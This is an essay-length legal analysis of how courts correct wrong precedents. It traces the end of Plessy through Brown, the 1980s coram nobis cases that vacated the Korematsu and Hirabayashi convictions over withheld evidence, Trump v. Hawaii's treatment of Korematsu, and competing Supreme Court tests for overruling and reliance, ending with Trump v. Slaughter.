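David Strauss, a law professor at the University of Chicago, reads Brown as the end of a gradual common-law development. Between 1938 and 1950 the Court raised the standard for separate schools until hardly any could have met it, and in Brown it concluded that none could. If he is right, courts that follow precedent can correct a serious mistake through small steps that each have support in earlier rulings. Warren's reliance on Sweatt and McLaurin is good evidence for his reading.

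Plessy had included the condition of equality since 1896, but the Court did not enforce it in 1899, when it let Georgia close a Black high school. The case law alone therefore does not explain why judges became stricter in 1938. Klarman thinks Brown could have gone either way, even after the later rulings. He found in the justices' private papers that most of them were "deeply conflicted", with several feeling that the law conflicted with their own values.

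Klarman attributes the end of separate but equal mainly to changes outside the courts. Black southerners moved to northern cities, where their votes mattered in national politics. The Second World War discredited racism and encouraged Black Americans to demand democracy at home, and during the Cold War the Soviet Union publicised American lynchings. Presidents Roosevelt and Truman replaced the justices. Klarman thinks these changes would have undermined segregation whatever the Court did. He concludes that correcting a wrong precedent starts outside the legal system, and that courts abandon the precedent once judges and the public no longer accept its assumptions.

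His theory explains the timing of Brown better than the timing of Gaines, which the Court decided before the war. It is also hard to test. Lassiter objects that "public opinion" is flexible enough to explain almost any result. In 1948, for example, the Court stopped judges from enforcing private agreements not to sell homes to Black buyers, although most white northerners opposed integrating their own neighbourhoods. If the Court had ruled the other way, public opinion could have explained that too. National opinion on Brown was split roughly in half, so it did not clearly favour either ruling.

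Klarman thinks Brown mattered mainly through what he calls a backlash. The decision radicalised white southern politics and helped bring to power officials who used violence against civil rights marchers. Television coverage of the attacks in Birmingham in 1963 and Selma in 1965 then built national support for the Civil Rights Act and the Voting Rights Act. Gerald Rosenberg, a political scientist who wrote *The Hollow Hope* (1991), thinks even this exaggerates Brown's effect, and that courts can correct a precedent and still change very little in people's lives.

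The historian David Garrow replied that Brown directly inspired the Montgomery boycott by putting the Supreme Court's authority on the protesters' side. He blamed the slow progress in schools on Brown II, which suggests that a firmer order might have worked better. Klarman considers the evidence for a link to the boycott weak. Whatever inspired the boycott, any explanation must include both it and the lawsuit, since six months of boycotting had not persuaded Alabama to change its laws. The legal historian Mark Tushnet argued that Brown established a principle against official discrimination with consequences far beyond southern schools, and that Klarman's account gave Black Americans too small a part in their own history.

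The school figures support both sides, for different years. The 1% in 1964 is strong evidence that the Court could do little while Congress and most presidents stayed uninvolved. The increase by 1967 owed much to the Civil Rights Act. But Lassiter points out that Klarman's book barely covers what happened afterwards, when court orders produced most of the largest increase. Between 1969 and 1973, President Richard Nixon's White House told officials to keep integration to the legal minimum, and opponents of busing cited the text of the Civil Rights Act. Federal judges ordered integration anyway, relying on Brown and on lawsuits that the NAACP had kept going.

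In 1974 the Supreme Court blocked a plan to integrate Detroit's schools with those of its suburbs. The decision followed a national backlash against busing, and four of the five justices in the majority were Nixon appointees. Lassiter accepts that it fits Klarman's theory better than Swann does. Courts had pushed desegregation further than Nixon wanted for several years, but the Supreme Court set a limit once he had replaced enough of the justices.

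## How Korematsu was repudiated

Lawyers ended separate but equal by bringing new cases, but no new case about exclusion orders ever came up, so Fred Korematsu's lawyers reopened his original case. In 1983 they persuaded a federal judge to vacate his conviction because the government had withheld evidence from the courts. The Supreme Court did not condemn its ruling until 2018, in an immigration case, and lawyers still disagree about whether it overruled Korematsu.

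### What the government withheld

Two researchers found most of the evidence in the early 1980s. Peter Irons, a lawyer and scholar, used the Freedom of Information Act to request the Justice Department's files on the wartime cases. According to Fisher, officials first told Irons that the files were lost, then found them at the Immigration and Naturalization Service, which had played no part in the cases. The files included memos in which government lawyers accused their superiors of suppressing evidence. Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga, a researcher for the commission that Congress set up in 1980, found the only surviving copy of General DeWitt's original report on the evacuation.

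DeWitt had sent this report to the War Department in April 1943, while Gordon Hirabayashi's case was before the Supreme Court. *Hirabayashi v. US* (Schroeder, 1987), an appeals court opinion, describes what happened next. DeWitt had written that nobody could safely separate loyal Japanese Americans from disloyal ones, adding, "It was not that there was insufficient time". This contradicted the government's lawyers, who were telling the justices that the emergency had left no time for individual hearings. War Department officials suggested about fifty-five changes, and DeWitt resisted before giving in. In the revised version, he wrote that "no ready means existed" for telling the two groups apart and that "time was of the essence". Officials burned the drafts and proofs of the original. When Justice Murphy attacked the phrase about time in his *Korematsu* dissent, he didn't know that the War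 Department had inserted it.

The Justice Department did not know about the original version either, but it withheld other evidence. Kenneth Ringle, a naval intelligence officer, had reported in January 1942 that Japanese Americans' culture did not make them a high risk, and that officials could quickly assess people individually. Edward Ennis, a principal author of the government's briefs, wrote to Charles Fahy, the solicitor general, who argues the federal government's cases in the Supreme Court. Ennis warned that keeping quiet about Ringle's findings "might approximate the suppression of evidence". The government's brief in *Hirabayashi* did not mention them.

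*Korematsu, Hirabayashi, and the Second Monster* points out that Ringle had published his views anonymously in *Harper's* in October 1942, although people often say that the government suppressed his report. Two groups supporting Korematsu cited the article to the Supreme Court. Fahy failed to tell the justices that the article was authentic and that its author was a respected officer in naval intelligence. His omission still mattered, because a court could easily discount an unsigned magazine article that contradicted a general's official report.

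DeWitt had also claimed that Japanese Americans were using illegal radio transmitters and signalling to ships from the shore. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had contradicted this, and the FCC had told DeWitt in detail that it had found no illegal transmissions. In 1944 John Burling, another Justice Department lawyer, wanted a footnote in the *Korematsu* brief to warn the Court. Patel, the judge who later reopened the case, reproduced the successive drafts in *Korematsu v. U.S.* (1984). In the first, the lawyers described DeWitt's claims as "in conflict with information in the possession of the Department of Justice". Fahy changed this to a conflict with "the views of this Department", which made contrary evidence look like a difference of opinion. The final brief did not mention a conflict.

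In *Fancy Dancing in the Marble Palace*, Irons accuses Fahy of knowingly misleading the justices on two crucial issues when he argued the case that October. Irons helped represent Korematsu and Hirabayashi in the 1980s, so he was not neutral, but the drafts make it hard to explain the omission from the brief as an oversight.

### Three petitions

Irons and another lawyer, Dale Minami, organised a team to reopen the convictions of Korematsu, Hirabayashi and Minoru Yasui. Yasui had broken the curfew in Oregon, and the Supreme Court had upheld his conviction on the same day as Hirabayashi's. According to Sacramento State's *November 1983*, the team filed a separate petition for each man in the court where his case began.

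They asked for a writ of coram nobis, which lets a court reopen a criminal conviction because of a fundamental error of fact after the sentence has been served. Prisoners normally use habeas corpus, but these men had left custody decades earlier. According to Schroeder, a petitioner must show that no more usual remedy is available, that he had good reason not to act sooner, that the conviction still has adverse consequences for him, and that the error was of the most fundamental kind. Because a trial court is correcting its own record, it can grant the writ without a higher court's permission, even if the Supreme Court has affirmed the conviction.

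The government asked Judge Marilyn Hall Patel to cancel Korematsu's conviction and dismiss the charge without looking into the alleged misconduct. Patel refused because prosecutors can drop only an ongoing prosecution, and this one had ended long before. She granted the writ on November 10, 1983, and gave her full reasons the following April. She found substantial support for the claim that the government had "deliberately omitted relevant information and provided misleading information". She said that nobody could now tell whether a fuller record would have changed the result in 1944, and that she did not need to decide this because withholding the evidence was enough to justify the writ.

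The judge in Yasui's case accepted the government's proposal, vacated his conviction and dismissed his petition, so Yasui lost his chance to prove the misconduct in court. He appealed too late. The appeals court let him try to excuse the delay, but he died before the matter was settled, and the court dismissed his appeal as moot.

Hirabayashi got a full hearing, at which Ennis and Herzig-Yoshinaga both testified. In 1986 Judge Voorhees cancelled Hirabayashi's conviction for refusing to report for exclusion but let his curfew conviction stand. Voorhees thought the Supreme Court would have upheld the curfew even if it had known DeWitt's real reasons, because a curfew was the milder restriction. Both sides appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

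The government now argued that the original report would have made no difference. It said the justices should already have realised that DeWitt was a racist who had made no judgment about urgency, because Hirabayashi's lawyers had quoted his remarks from a newspaper in 1943. Schroeder answered that a newspaper clipping from the defence was much weaker evidence than DeWitt's own report, and that the government had assured the justices that the danger was real and urgent. In September 1987 the Ninth Circuit ordered both convictions cancelled.

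The Ninth Circuit also went further than Patel in concluding that the evidence would probably have affected the Supreme Court's reasoning. This conclusion has some support. When Justice Frankfurter asked in 1944 whether DeWitt could lawfully have excluded people out of hostility while seeing no danger from them, Fahy conceded that he could not. Fisher reports Irons's finding that five justices had serious doubts about DeWitt's orders in 1943 but joined the ruling for wartime unity. Five votes could have decided the case the other way. But the justices would still have wanted unity, and DeWitt's original report did not amount to an admission that he saw no danger, so Patel's caution seems justified.

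### Why the precedent survived

Cancelling a conviction does not change the rule the court applied. Suppose a tenant loses his deposit because a court finds that he left without written notice, and he later proves that he gave notice and the landlord hid the letter. The court can reopen his case and order the landlord to return the money, but the next tenant who leaves without notice will still lose her deposit.

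Korematsu's lawyers had shown that the government misled the courts about the facts of 1942, but they had not changed the rule that judges should accept the military's assessment of such facts. Patel wrote that she had "no power" to correct errors of law, and that the Supreme Court's decision stood "for whatever precedential value it may still have", which she thought was very limited. Still, a later government could have cited *Korematsu* and claimed that its facts were true this time.

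The withheld evidence also counts against the rule, because it shows how easily the government can mislead a court that does not check its claims. But this was an argument for changing the law, which only the Supreme Court could do.

The cases did not return to the Supreme Court because the government chose not to appeal to it. Korematsu and Hirabayashi had won, and a winning party generally cannot appeal just to obtain a better precedent. The Justice Department accepted Patel's ruling, and after losing in the Ninth Circuit it did not take *Hirabayashi* any further. It presumably did not want to defend the convictions or its own conduct before the justices. An appeal might not have led them to overrule the wartime rulings, since they could have affirmed because of the withheld evidence alone, but it would have given them a direct opportunity to reconsider both.

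On May 20, 2011, Acting Solicitor General Neal Katyal published a confession of error on behalf of his office. As Fisher reports, Katyal acknowledged that Fahy had not told the Court about the naval intelligence findings, or told it that the FBI and the FCC had discredited the claims about radio transmitters. He added that the "special credence" the justices give to the solicitor general requires "absolute candor". He made this admission in a public statement rather than in a pending case, so it did not affect either precedent.

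### What the Court wrote in 2018

As a candidate, Donald Trump called for a "total and complete shutdown" of Muslims entering the United States. As president, he restricted entry from several countries, most with Muslim majorities. In *Trump v. Hawaii*, five justices upheld the third version of his policy, whose text did not mention religion. Chief Justice John Roberts required only that the government's security reasons satisfy rational-basis review, a lenient test similar to the one in *Hirabayashi*.

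Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, saw "stark parallels" between *Trump v. Hawaii* and *Korematsu*. In both cases, she argued, the Court approved a discriminatory order, accepted stereotypes about a group's supposed inability to assimilate, let the government cite a vague threat without revealing its intelligence, and ignored strong evidence of hostility. She accused the majority of replacing one gravely wrong decision with another.

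Roberts replied that "Korematsu has nothing to do with this case". Forcibly relocating citizens "to concentration camps, solely and explicitly on the basis of race", he wrote, was "objectively unlawful and outside the scope of Presidential authority". By contrast, he called the travel ban a "facially neutral policy" about admitting foreigners, which any president could have adopted. He then sought "to make express what is already obvious", that *Korematsu* was gravely wrong from the start, had been overruled "in the court of history", and "has no place in law under the Constitution". The last phrase comes from Justice Jackson's 1944 dissent.

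Roberts condemned something that the 1944 majority had not claimed to approve. The Court had upheld exclusion from the coast and put off the question of long-term detention. Justice Black wrote that the Court's duty would be clear in a case about "the imprisonment of a loyal citizen in a concentration camp because of racial prejudice", but he denied that Korematsu's was such a case. A judge who made the same denial today could agree with Roberts about what is unlawful and still uphold an exclusion order.

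Roberts also treated the mistake as one about the limits of presidential power. *Korematsu, Hirabayashi, and the Second Monster* objects that this implies Congress could have authorised what the president could not. Congress had backed the orders in March 1942 by making it a crime to disobey them. Roberts did not mention scrutiny, but according to the essay, the Court's real error in *Korematsu* was to promise rigid scrutiny of racial distinctions and then not apply it. The army removed orphans and hospital patients of Japanese ancestry, who threatened nobody, while it left American citizens of German and Italian ancestry alone.

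His word "explicitly" narrows the passage further. Roosevelt's Executive Order 9066 named no ethnic group, but DeWitt's orders under it did. If DeWitt had excluded the same people without mentioning ancestry, the government could have called his orders facially neutral too.

### Did the Court overrule Korematsu?

The argument that *Trump v. Hawaii* overruled *Korematsu* starts with the plain words of the opinion, which Roberts wrote for a majority. Sotomayor, who dissented and had reason to deny him credit, wrote that the Court was "finally overruling Korematsu" and called this "laudable and long overdue". *Korematsu, Hirabayashi, and the Second Monster* treats her agreement as perhaps the best evidence that the precedent is gone. It is also hard to imagine a court relying on *Korematsu* to approve another mass removal. If the justices could overrule it only in a case about an exclusion order,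 they would have had to wait until the government removed another group from its homes.

But Roberts himself said that *Korematsu* had nothing to do with the travel ban, and the ban would have survived if he had left out his passage on *Korematsu*. Jacobson (2021), in *Pressure on the Trigger Will Now Fire the Weapon*, therefore classes the passage as dicta and argues that *Korematsu* was not overruled. Even if Roberts had to answer Sotomayor's comparison, he only had to distinguish the two cases, and his distinction would have worked equally well if *Korematsu* had been right.

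No judgment depended on what Roberts wrote about *Korematsu*, so strictly speaking it is a dictum, which repudiates the decision without overruling it. The difference is small in practice, because seven of the nine justices signed opinions treating *Korematsu* as wrong, and a lower-court judge would need a very good reason to ignore them. The Court had dealt with *Plessy* in the opposite way. In *Gayle v. Browder* it gave no reasons, but it affirmed a judgment against segregated buses that could not have stood if *Plessy* were still good law.

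A more serious criticism is that the Court rejected the result of *Korematsu* but kept its deference to the government. Katyal, who had argued and lost the case against the travel ban in the Supreme Court, made this criticism in a 2019 article also titled *Trump v. Hawaii*, whose subtitle describes *Korematsu* as both overturned and revived. *Masquerading Behind a Facade of National Security* likewise argues that the Court repudiated mass racial incarceration while repeating the extreme deference that had allowed it. Eric Yamamoto, one of Korematsu's lawyers in the 1980s, has written a book connecting the wartime cases with later security policies. *Requiem for Korematsu* (2019), a review of the book, explains Yamamoto's view that only independent and sceptical judges can protect civil liberties when fear about security combines with racial or religious hostility.

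*Korematsu, Hirabayashi, and the Second Monster* accepts that both majorities were too trusting, but rejects the idea that the travel ban case revived *Korematsu*. The wartime orders uprooted citizens inside the country because of their ancestry, whereas the ban kept out foreigners who were still abroad. The Court has also accepted the government's word about security threats in many other cases, partly because disclosing the underlying intelligence can be dangerous. If that is right, even clearly overruling *Korematsu* would have left most of this deference in place. Judges would still have needed a separate reason to demand evidence, and the strongest is what the coram nobis cases revealed about the government's claims in 1943 and 1944.

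### Hirabayashi still stands

Roberts did not mention *Hirabayashi*. *Korematsu, Hirabayashi, and the Second Monster* argues that it may now be the more dangerous precedent, because the curfew it upheld was much milder than removal. A government could cite it to support mass registration, surveillance or identity cards for one group, and argue that none of these resembles what Roberts condemned.

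Lawyers and judges have kept citing *Hirabayashi* without embarrassment. The solicitor general cited it in 1986 to defend jailing people before trial. Justice Clarence Thomas cited it in a 2004 dissent for the idea that courts owe great deference to the executive's findings of fact, the same idea that had led the Court to err in *Hirabayashi*. In June 2018, the same month as *Trump v. Hawaii*, Defense Department lawyers used it in a case before a military commission at Guantanamo Bay.

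*Hirabayashi* arguably fell along with *Korematsu*, since Black had relied on it so heavily. The essay answers that American law has no doctrine of silent overruling by inference. This is too strong, because Judge Rives held in *Browder v. Gayle* that later decisions had impliedly overruled *Plessy*, and the Supreme Court affirmed the judgment. But Rives could cite a series of rulings against segregation in schools, parks and beaches, while a judge who wanted to discard *Hirabayashi* would have mainly one passage about concentration camps.

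Judge Voorhees showed in 1986 that a court could reject exclusion and still accept a curfew. The Ninth Circuit reversed his ruling on the curfew because the *Korematsu* majority had used the same reasoning for both measures. That is a good argument for treating the two precedents alike, but the Ninth Circuit was considering what the justices would have done in the 1940s, and it had no power to overrule their decision.

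### Korematsu in disputes over immigration

Opponents of the Trump administration's immigration policies now cite *Korematsu* as a warning. Bloch (2026), in *A Case Against Mass Deportation*, surveys how courts have used it since 2018 and calls it a "negative precedent", meaning that later judges can treat an overturned holding as a guide to what the law does not allow. Justice John Paul Stevens used *Korematsu* in a similar way in the 1990s. In a footnote to his dissent in *Reno v. Flores*, a case about children in immigration detention, he compared the majority's failure to protect the children's rights with the Court's failure in 1944. In October 2025, Root called *Korematsu* an "all-too-timely warning" about judges who defer to presidents.

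Bloch argues that the condemnation of *Korematsu* supports individual hearings for detained immigrants and closer scrutiny of emergency powers. The wartime record is good evidence for his argument about hearings. The government claimed it had no time to consider people individually, but this was not DeWitt's original reason, and a naval intelligence expert had reported that individual assessments were feasible. A judge who hears a similar claim today has grounds to ask what evidence supports it.

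Bloch's argument has less force against the power to detain itself. He acknowledges that courts defer enormously to the executive on detaining noncitizens, and government lawyers can point out that Roberts condemned the relocation of citizens. One example is the Alien Enemies Act, which allows a president to detain and deport nationals of a hostile country. Roosevelt's government used it against Japanese immigrants, and during his 2024 campaign Trump discussed invoking it. Bloch's account ends at Trump's inauguration in January 2025, so he treats Trump's use of the act as a plan and does not cover later litigation. Because Congress passed the act and it applies only to noncitizens, a challenger could not simply quote Roberts's objection to a president relocating citizens without authority. The withheld evidence would be more useful, at least where a court is willing to examine whether the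 threat the president describes is real.

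## Tests for overruling and the weight of reliance

In *Brown*, Chief Justice Warren rejected separate but equal in schools without discussing stare decisis or explaining when the Supreme Court may overrule its own precedents. Later justices have listed factors to weigh before overruling. Their lists are similar, but they can lead to different conclusions about how soon the Court should have overruled *Plessy*.

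### The American tests

Discussions of when to overrule a precedent usually start with Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *Burnet v. Coronado Oil & Gas Co.* (1932). The majority had followed a ten-year-old precedent and barred the federal government from taxing a company's income from oil land it leased from Oklahoma. Brandeis accepted that it usually matters more for a rule to be settled than settled right, because a legislature can change a bad rule. But Congress cannot reverse a constitutional ruling by statute. An amendment needs two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states, so Brandeis thought the Court had to correct its constitutional mistakes itself.

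His argument works best for rulings that stop a legislature from acting, like the one on oil income. *Plessy* and *Korematsu* permitted segregation and wartime exclusion but did not require them, so an ordinary statute could have ended either practice. But around 1900 southern states were taking the vote away from most of their Black citizens, so the people *Plessy* harmed had little more hope of repealing segregation laws than of amending the Constitution.

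The Court is much slower to overrule its readings of statutes, which Congress can correct. In *Kimble v. Marvel Entertainment* (2015), it kept a 1964 rule that patent holders cannot collect royalties for use of an invention after the patent expires. The inventor of a Spider-Man toy therefore lost his royalties. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that stare decisis means "sticking to some wrong decisions", and that the Court needs a special justification to overrule a decision, beyond the belief that it was wrong.

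Constitutional precedents get less protection, especially recent ones. In *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), the Court let juries in death penalty cases hear about a murder's effect on the victim's family, overruling two decisions from 1987 and 1989. Chief Justice William Rehnquist pointed out that both had been decided 5–4 and that lower courts had struggled to apply them consistently. He wrote that the Court had never felt bound by decisions that were unworkable or badly reasoned. In his view, stare decisis is strongest for rules about property and contract, on which people rely, and weakest for rules of procedure and evidence.

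A year later, in *Planned Parenthood of Southeastern Pa. v. Casey* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to overrule *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that recognised a constitutional right to abortion. Three justices explained why in a joint opinion. They considered whether the rule had proved unworkable, whether people had relied on it, whether later law had left it a remnant of an abandoned doctrine, and whether the facts, or people's understanding of them, had changed. According to the encyclopedia entry *Planned Parenthood v. Casey 505 U.S. 833 (1992)*, they hinted that some of them might not have joined *Roe* in the first place.

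In *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), the Court overruled a 1977 decision that had let public-sector unions charge fees to workers who did not join. Justice Samuel Alito considered the quality of the earlier decision's reasoning, which was not one of the *Casey* questions, as well as workability, consistency with related decisions, later developments and reliance.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh reduced these factors to three questions in a separate opinion in *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), which required state juries to be unanimous to convict someone of a serious crime. Was the earlier decision egregiously wrong, not merely wrong? Has it significantly harmed the law or people? Would overruling it unduly upset the expectations of those who relied on it?

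In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court overruled both *Roe* and *Casey*. Justice Alito's majority opinion relied on five factors: the nature of the error, the quality of the reasoning, workability, disruption to other areas of law, and "the absence of concrete reliance". Changed facts were not among them. Alito pointed to the flag-salute decision of 1943, in which the Court had overruled a three-year-old precedent simply because it recognised its mistake.

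Justice Clarence Thomas would not use a list of factors to decide when to overrule a precedent. In *Gamble v. United States* (2019), the Court kept an old rule that lets a state and the federal government each prosecute someone for the same conduct. Thomas agreed with the result but wrote separately that the Court should never follow a demonstrably erroneous precedent, meaning one that no permissible reading of the legal text can support. If the text allows several readings and an earlier court picked one, he would let later courts follow that reading.

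The last two columns of the table apply each test to *Plessy*, on the assumption that the judge already thinks it was wrong.

| Test | What favours overruling | How reliance counts | Overrule *Plessy* in 1900? | In 1954? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brandeis in *Burnet* (1932) | Constitutional error, experience, better reasoning | Not a separate factor | Probably | Yes |
| *Payne* (1991) | Bad reasoning, unworkability, close votes, strong dissents | Most for property and contract | Possibly | Probably |
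| *Casey* (1992) | Unworkability, abandoned doctrine, changed facts or understanding | Includes people's life plans | Probably not | Yes |
| *Kimble* (2015) | A special justification beyond error | Extra weight for contract and property | Covers statutes only | Covers statutes only |
| *Janus* (2018) | Bad reasoning, unworkability, inconsistency, later developments | One factor among several | Probably | Yes |
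| Thomas in *Gamble* (2019) | Demonstrable error | Not at all | Yes | Yes |
| Kavanaugh in *Ramos* (2020) | Egregious error and significant harm | Can prevent overruling if the upset is undue | Probably | Yes |
| *Dobbs* (2022) | Serious error, bad reasoning, unworkability, disruption of other law | Only if concrete | Yes | Yes |

### *Plessy* in 1900

These tests assume a judge who already thinks the precedent was wrong. They would not have led a judge who thought *Plessy* was right to overrule it, and six of the seven justices in the *Plessy* majority were still on the Court in 1900.

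A judge who agreed with Harlan would have found *Casey*'s test the hardest to meet. Little had changed in four years, and the Court had not abandoned any doctrine that *Plessy* depended on. Whether she could have called *Plessy* unworkable depends on what "unworkable" means. If a rule is workable when officials can follow it, *Plessy* was workable, since a railway only had to add a coach or a partition. By that definition it was still workable in 1954, because school boards had no difficulty running two sets of schools.

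But *Plessy* also required equality, and a rule might count as workable only if courts can enforce all of it. The Court failed to enforce equality in *Cumming* in 1899. In *Sweatt* the justices compared two law schools in detail, but they could not have done the same for every primary school in the South. A judge who read "workable" this way could have called *Plessy* unworkable in 1954, and would have had some grounds for doing so in 1900.

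"Changed facts" is just as flexible. The world had changed by 1954 in that public schooling had become far more important. Segregation had always been insulting, but more people, including the justices, now recognised this. If a change in understanding is enough, the judge in 1900 could say that she understood the facts better than the majority had. But if society's understanding has to change, she would have had to keep a ruling she knew was wrong until enough people agreed with her.

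### Two explanations of *Brown*

The justices in *Casey* had to explain why the Court had been right to overrule *Plessy* but should not overrule *Roe*. According to the Court's official summary, *Brown* rested on "facts, or an understanding of facts, changed from those" behind the earlier ruling, so the country could see it as a response to changed circumstances. The joint opinion also agreed with Harlan that *Plessy* had been wrong from the start, though people who contrast *Casey* with *Dobbs* sometimes overlook this. The justices emphasised the changed facts because they thought nothing similar had happened since *Roe*.

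In *Dobbs*, Alito put the original error first. He wrote that *Plessy* was "egregiously wrong" on the day the Court decided it and that the Court should have overruled it at the earliest opportunity. He asked whether the dissenters really thought overruling *Plessy* was unjustified until the country had lived through half a century of segregation.

Justices Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan replied in their joint dissent that changes in both law and facts had required the end of *Plessy*. They added that Alito's method might never have led to *Brown*. He gave great weight to the state laws in force in 1868, when the states ratified the Fourteenth Amendment. Segregated schools were common then, and Warren had found the amendment's history inconclusive. A judge who used history this way could well have concluded that *Plessy* was right, and a willingness to correct egregious errors quickly would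 then have made no difference.

*Casey* describes Warren's opinion more accurately, since Warren relied on modern psychological knowledge and the modern importance of schools. But Alito better explains when the Court had reason to act, because Black passengers and pupils did not need new research to know that segregation degraded them. However, his approach also allows a mistaken judge to act as quickly as a correct one.

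Alito also made *Brown* sound bolder than it was. He wrote in *Dobbs* that *Brown* overruled *Plessy* and six other precedents that had applied separate but equal, citing the page on which Warren listed six education cases. Black students had won four of those cases, including *Sweatt* and *McLaurin*, on which Warren relied. Warren also limited his ruling to public education. *Brown* rejected the doctrine behind the six cases, but it hardly needed to overrule judgments in favour of Black students.

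### Contracts, institutions and life plans

Courts give reliance the most weight when it concerns contracts and property. If a company buys a patent licence on the assumption that royalties will end with the patent, it can show what a change in the rule would cost. But even signed contracts do not always save a precedent. In *Janus*, unions had many agreements that depended on the fees at issue, but Alito answered that most of these agreements would expire within a few years, and that the Court's earlier criticism of the precedent had warned the unions not to count on it. On this view, justices who dislike a precedent can weaken the case for keeping it just by criticising it over several years.

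Legislatures also rely on precedents when they design institutions. Replacing an agency or a school system may take years of legislation and affect people who never signed a contract based on the precedent. In *Hilton v. South Carolina Public Railways Commission* (1991), a case about a statute, the Court said that stare decisis has "added force" when legislatures and citizens have acted in reliance on an earlier decision.

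Reliance is harder to assess when people have planned their lives around a precedent. The joint opinion in *Casey* reasoned that for two decades people had made choices about relationships and work knowing that abortion was available if contraception failed. Alito replied in *Dobbs* that courts are poorly equipped to judge such claims about society, and that such reliance was too intangible to count. He was right that it is harder to measure than a royalty payment. But judges who count only what they can measure will favour parties with written agreements over people who planned their education or careers around a right, even if the second group has more to lose.

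### Reliance by those who gain from a wrong

Southern states had relied heavily on *Plessy*. In 1954 seventeen states required segregated schools, and they had built schools, hired teachers and planned bus routes accordingly. John W. Davis, the lawyer for South Carolina, told the justices in 1953 that courts should no longer disturb a principle that people had relied on for so long, an argument Warren did not address in *Brown*.

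One answer is that only legitimate reliance counts. In a 2018 case about sales tax, the Court gave little weight to the interests of businesses whose customers had been avoiding tax they already owed. But it is hard to decide what makes reliance illegitimate. If it is illegitimate whenever the precedent was wrong, it can never be a reason to keep a wrong precedent, and a correct precedent can be kept without it.

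The southern states' reliance claim fails even without that step, because they had not followed the rule they claimed to rely on. *Plessy* required equality, and for decades most of these states had spent far less on Black schools than on white ones. They had actually relied on the courts' failure to enforce the equality requirement. A state that had paid for truly equal schools would have had a stronger claim, though still a weak one against the children it segregated.

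Justice Neil Gorsuch gave another answer in *Ramos*, where Louisiana and Oregon had relied on a 1972 decision that let them convict people by divided juries. He wrote that the dissenters had overlooked "the reliance interests of the American people" in their constitutional liberties. This helps judges remember to count the people a wrong precedent hurts. But calling their interest reliance stretches the word, since Black families in 1950 could hardly have planned their lives around a right that no court would enforce. It is clearer to say that a precedent's harm can outweigh other people's reliance on it.

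Courts can also rule a practice unlawful and allow time to end it. The justices did this in *Brown II*, but the delay mostly protected officials who wanted to keep segregation. Black teachers' reliance deserved more care than it got. Many had built careers in segregated schools and lost their jobs when districts merged the schools. They had gained little from *Plessy*, and districts could have protected their jobs without keeping any school segregated.

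### Overruling a method but keeping its results

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) the Court found another way to limit the disruption caused by overruling a precedent. It overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 decision that required judges to accept a government agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. Lower courts had used *Chevron* in thousands of cases. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, but that earlier rulings upholding particular agency actions under *Chevron* would remain precedents, and that their reliance on *Chevron* was not a sufficient reason to overturn them.

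This changes the calculation in the earlier example of path dependence, where a court kept a bad rule because fifteen rulings or institutions depended on it. If the court can replace the rule and leave twelve of them undisturbed, the harm falls from 15 units to 3, below the 10 units of good from overruling, and the court should overrule. But some of the surviving rulings may be wrong, and agencies and companies can go on relying on them.

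The method suits a precedent about how judges should interpret statutes, since many interpretations reached under *Chevron* were probably right anyway. It would have been useless for *Plessy*. If the Court had declared in 1954 that states could create no new segregated schools but could keep the existing ones, nearly every Black child in the South would have stayed in the same classroom. The existing schools were the harm that *Brown* was meant to end, so a court could not preserve them for the sake of stability.

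### *Trump v. Slaughter*

Two years later the justices divided over institutional reliance. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court had held that President Franklin Roosevelt could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an agency that polices unfair business practices, only for causes listed in a statute, such as neglect of duty. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed an FTC commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, because her service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities. A district court ruled for her under *Humphrey's*. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed that decision six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

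Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, and that the president can answer for its use only if he can remove the officials who exercise it. He relied on a decision by the First Congress in 1789 and on *Myers v. United States*, a 1926 case about a postmaster. In *Humphrey's*, the Court had declined to apply *Myers* to the FTC in 1935 by calling the commission's work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". Roberts rejected those labels because the commission makes binding rules, investigates companies and sues them, all of which he considered executive work. He argued that later cases had already reduced *Humphrey's* to almost nothing, and wrote, "If anything more is left of Humphrey's, we overrule it."

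Roberts considered the quality of the reasoning, consistency with other cases, workability and reliance, and found that all four favoured overruling. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, disagreed on every one.

On consistency, Roberts said the Supreme Court had applied *Humphrey's* only once, in 1958. Sotomayor thought this showed how few disputes the rule had caused. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, notes that courts at first applied the precedent broadly to protect members of multimember boards. The justices refused to extend it in 2010 and 2020, so Roberts could cite those decisions as evidence that the precedent no longer fitted.

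Roberts and Sotomayor disagreed about workability, much as judges might over *Plessy*. Roberts listed five competing views of which agencies *Humphrey's* protected, taken from recent opinions and from Slaughter's own brief. Sotomayor answered that Congress had applied the rule for ninety years without difficulty. She blamed the recent confusion on the Court's emergency orders, which had let Trump dismiss officials before the Court overruled the precedent. But several of the opinions Roberts cited came before those orders, and the Court's own narrowing of *Humphrey's* in 2010 and 2020 probably explains more of the confusion.

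Congress had relied on *Humphrey's*. According to Sotomayor, the House amended the bill for the National Labor Relations Board within weeks of the 1935 ruling, expressly to take advantage of it, and Congress went on to create dozens of agencies with similar protections. Roberts replied that Congress may have relied on the precedent "in taking more power for itself", but that this reliance was not legitimate. He compared it to adverse possession, the rule that someone who occupies another person's land for long enough can become its owner, and wrote that no branch of government can gain power that way.

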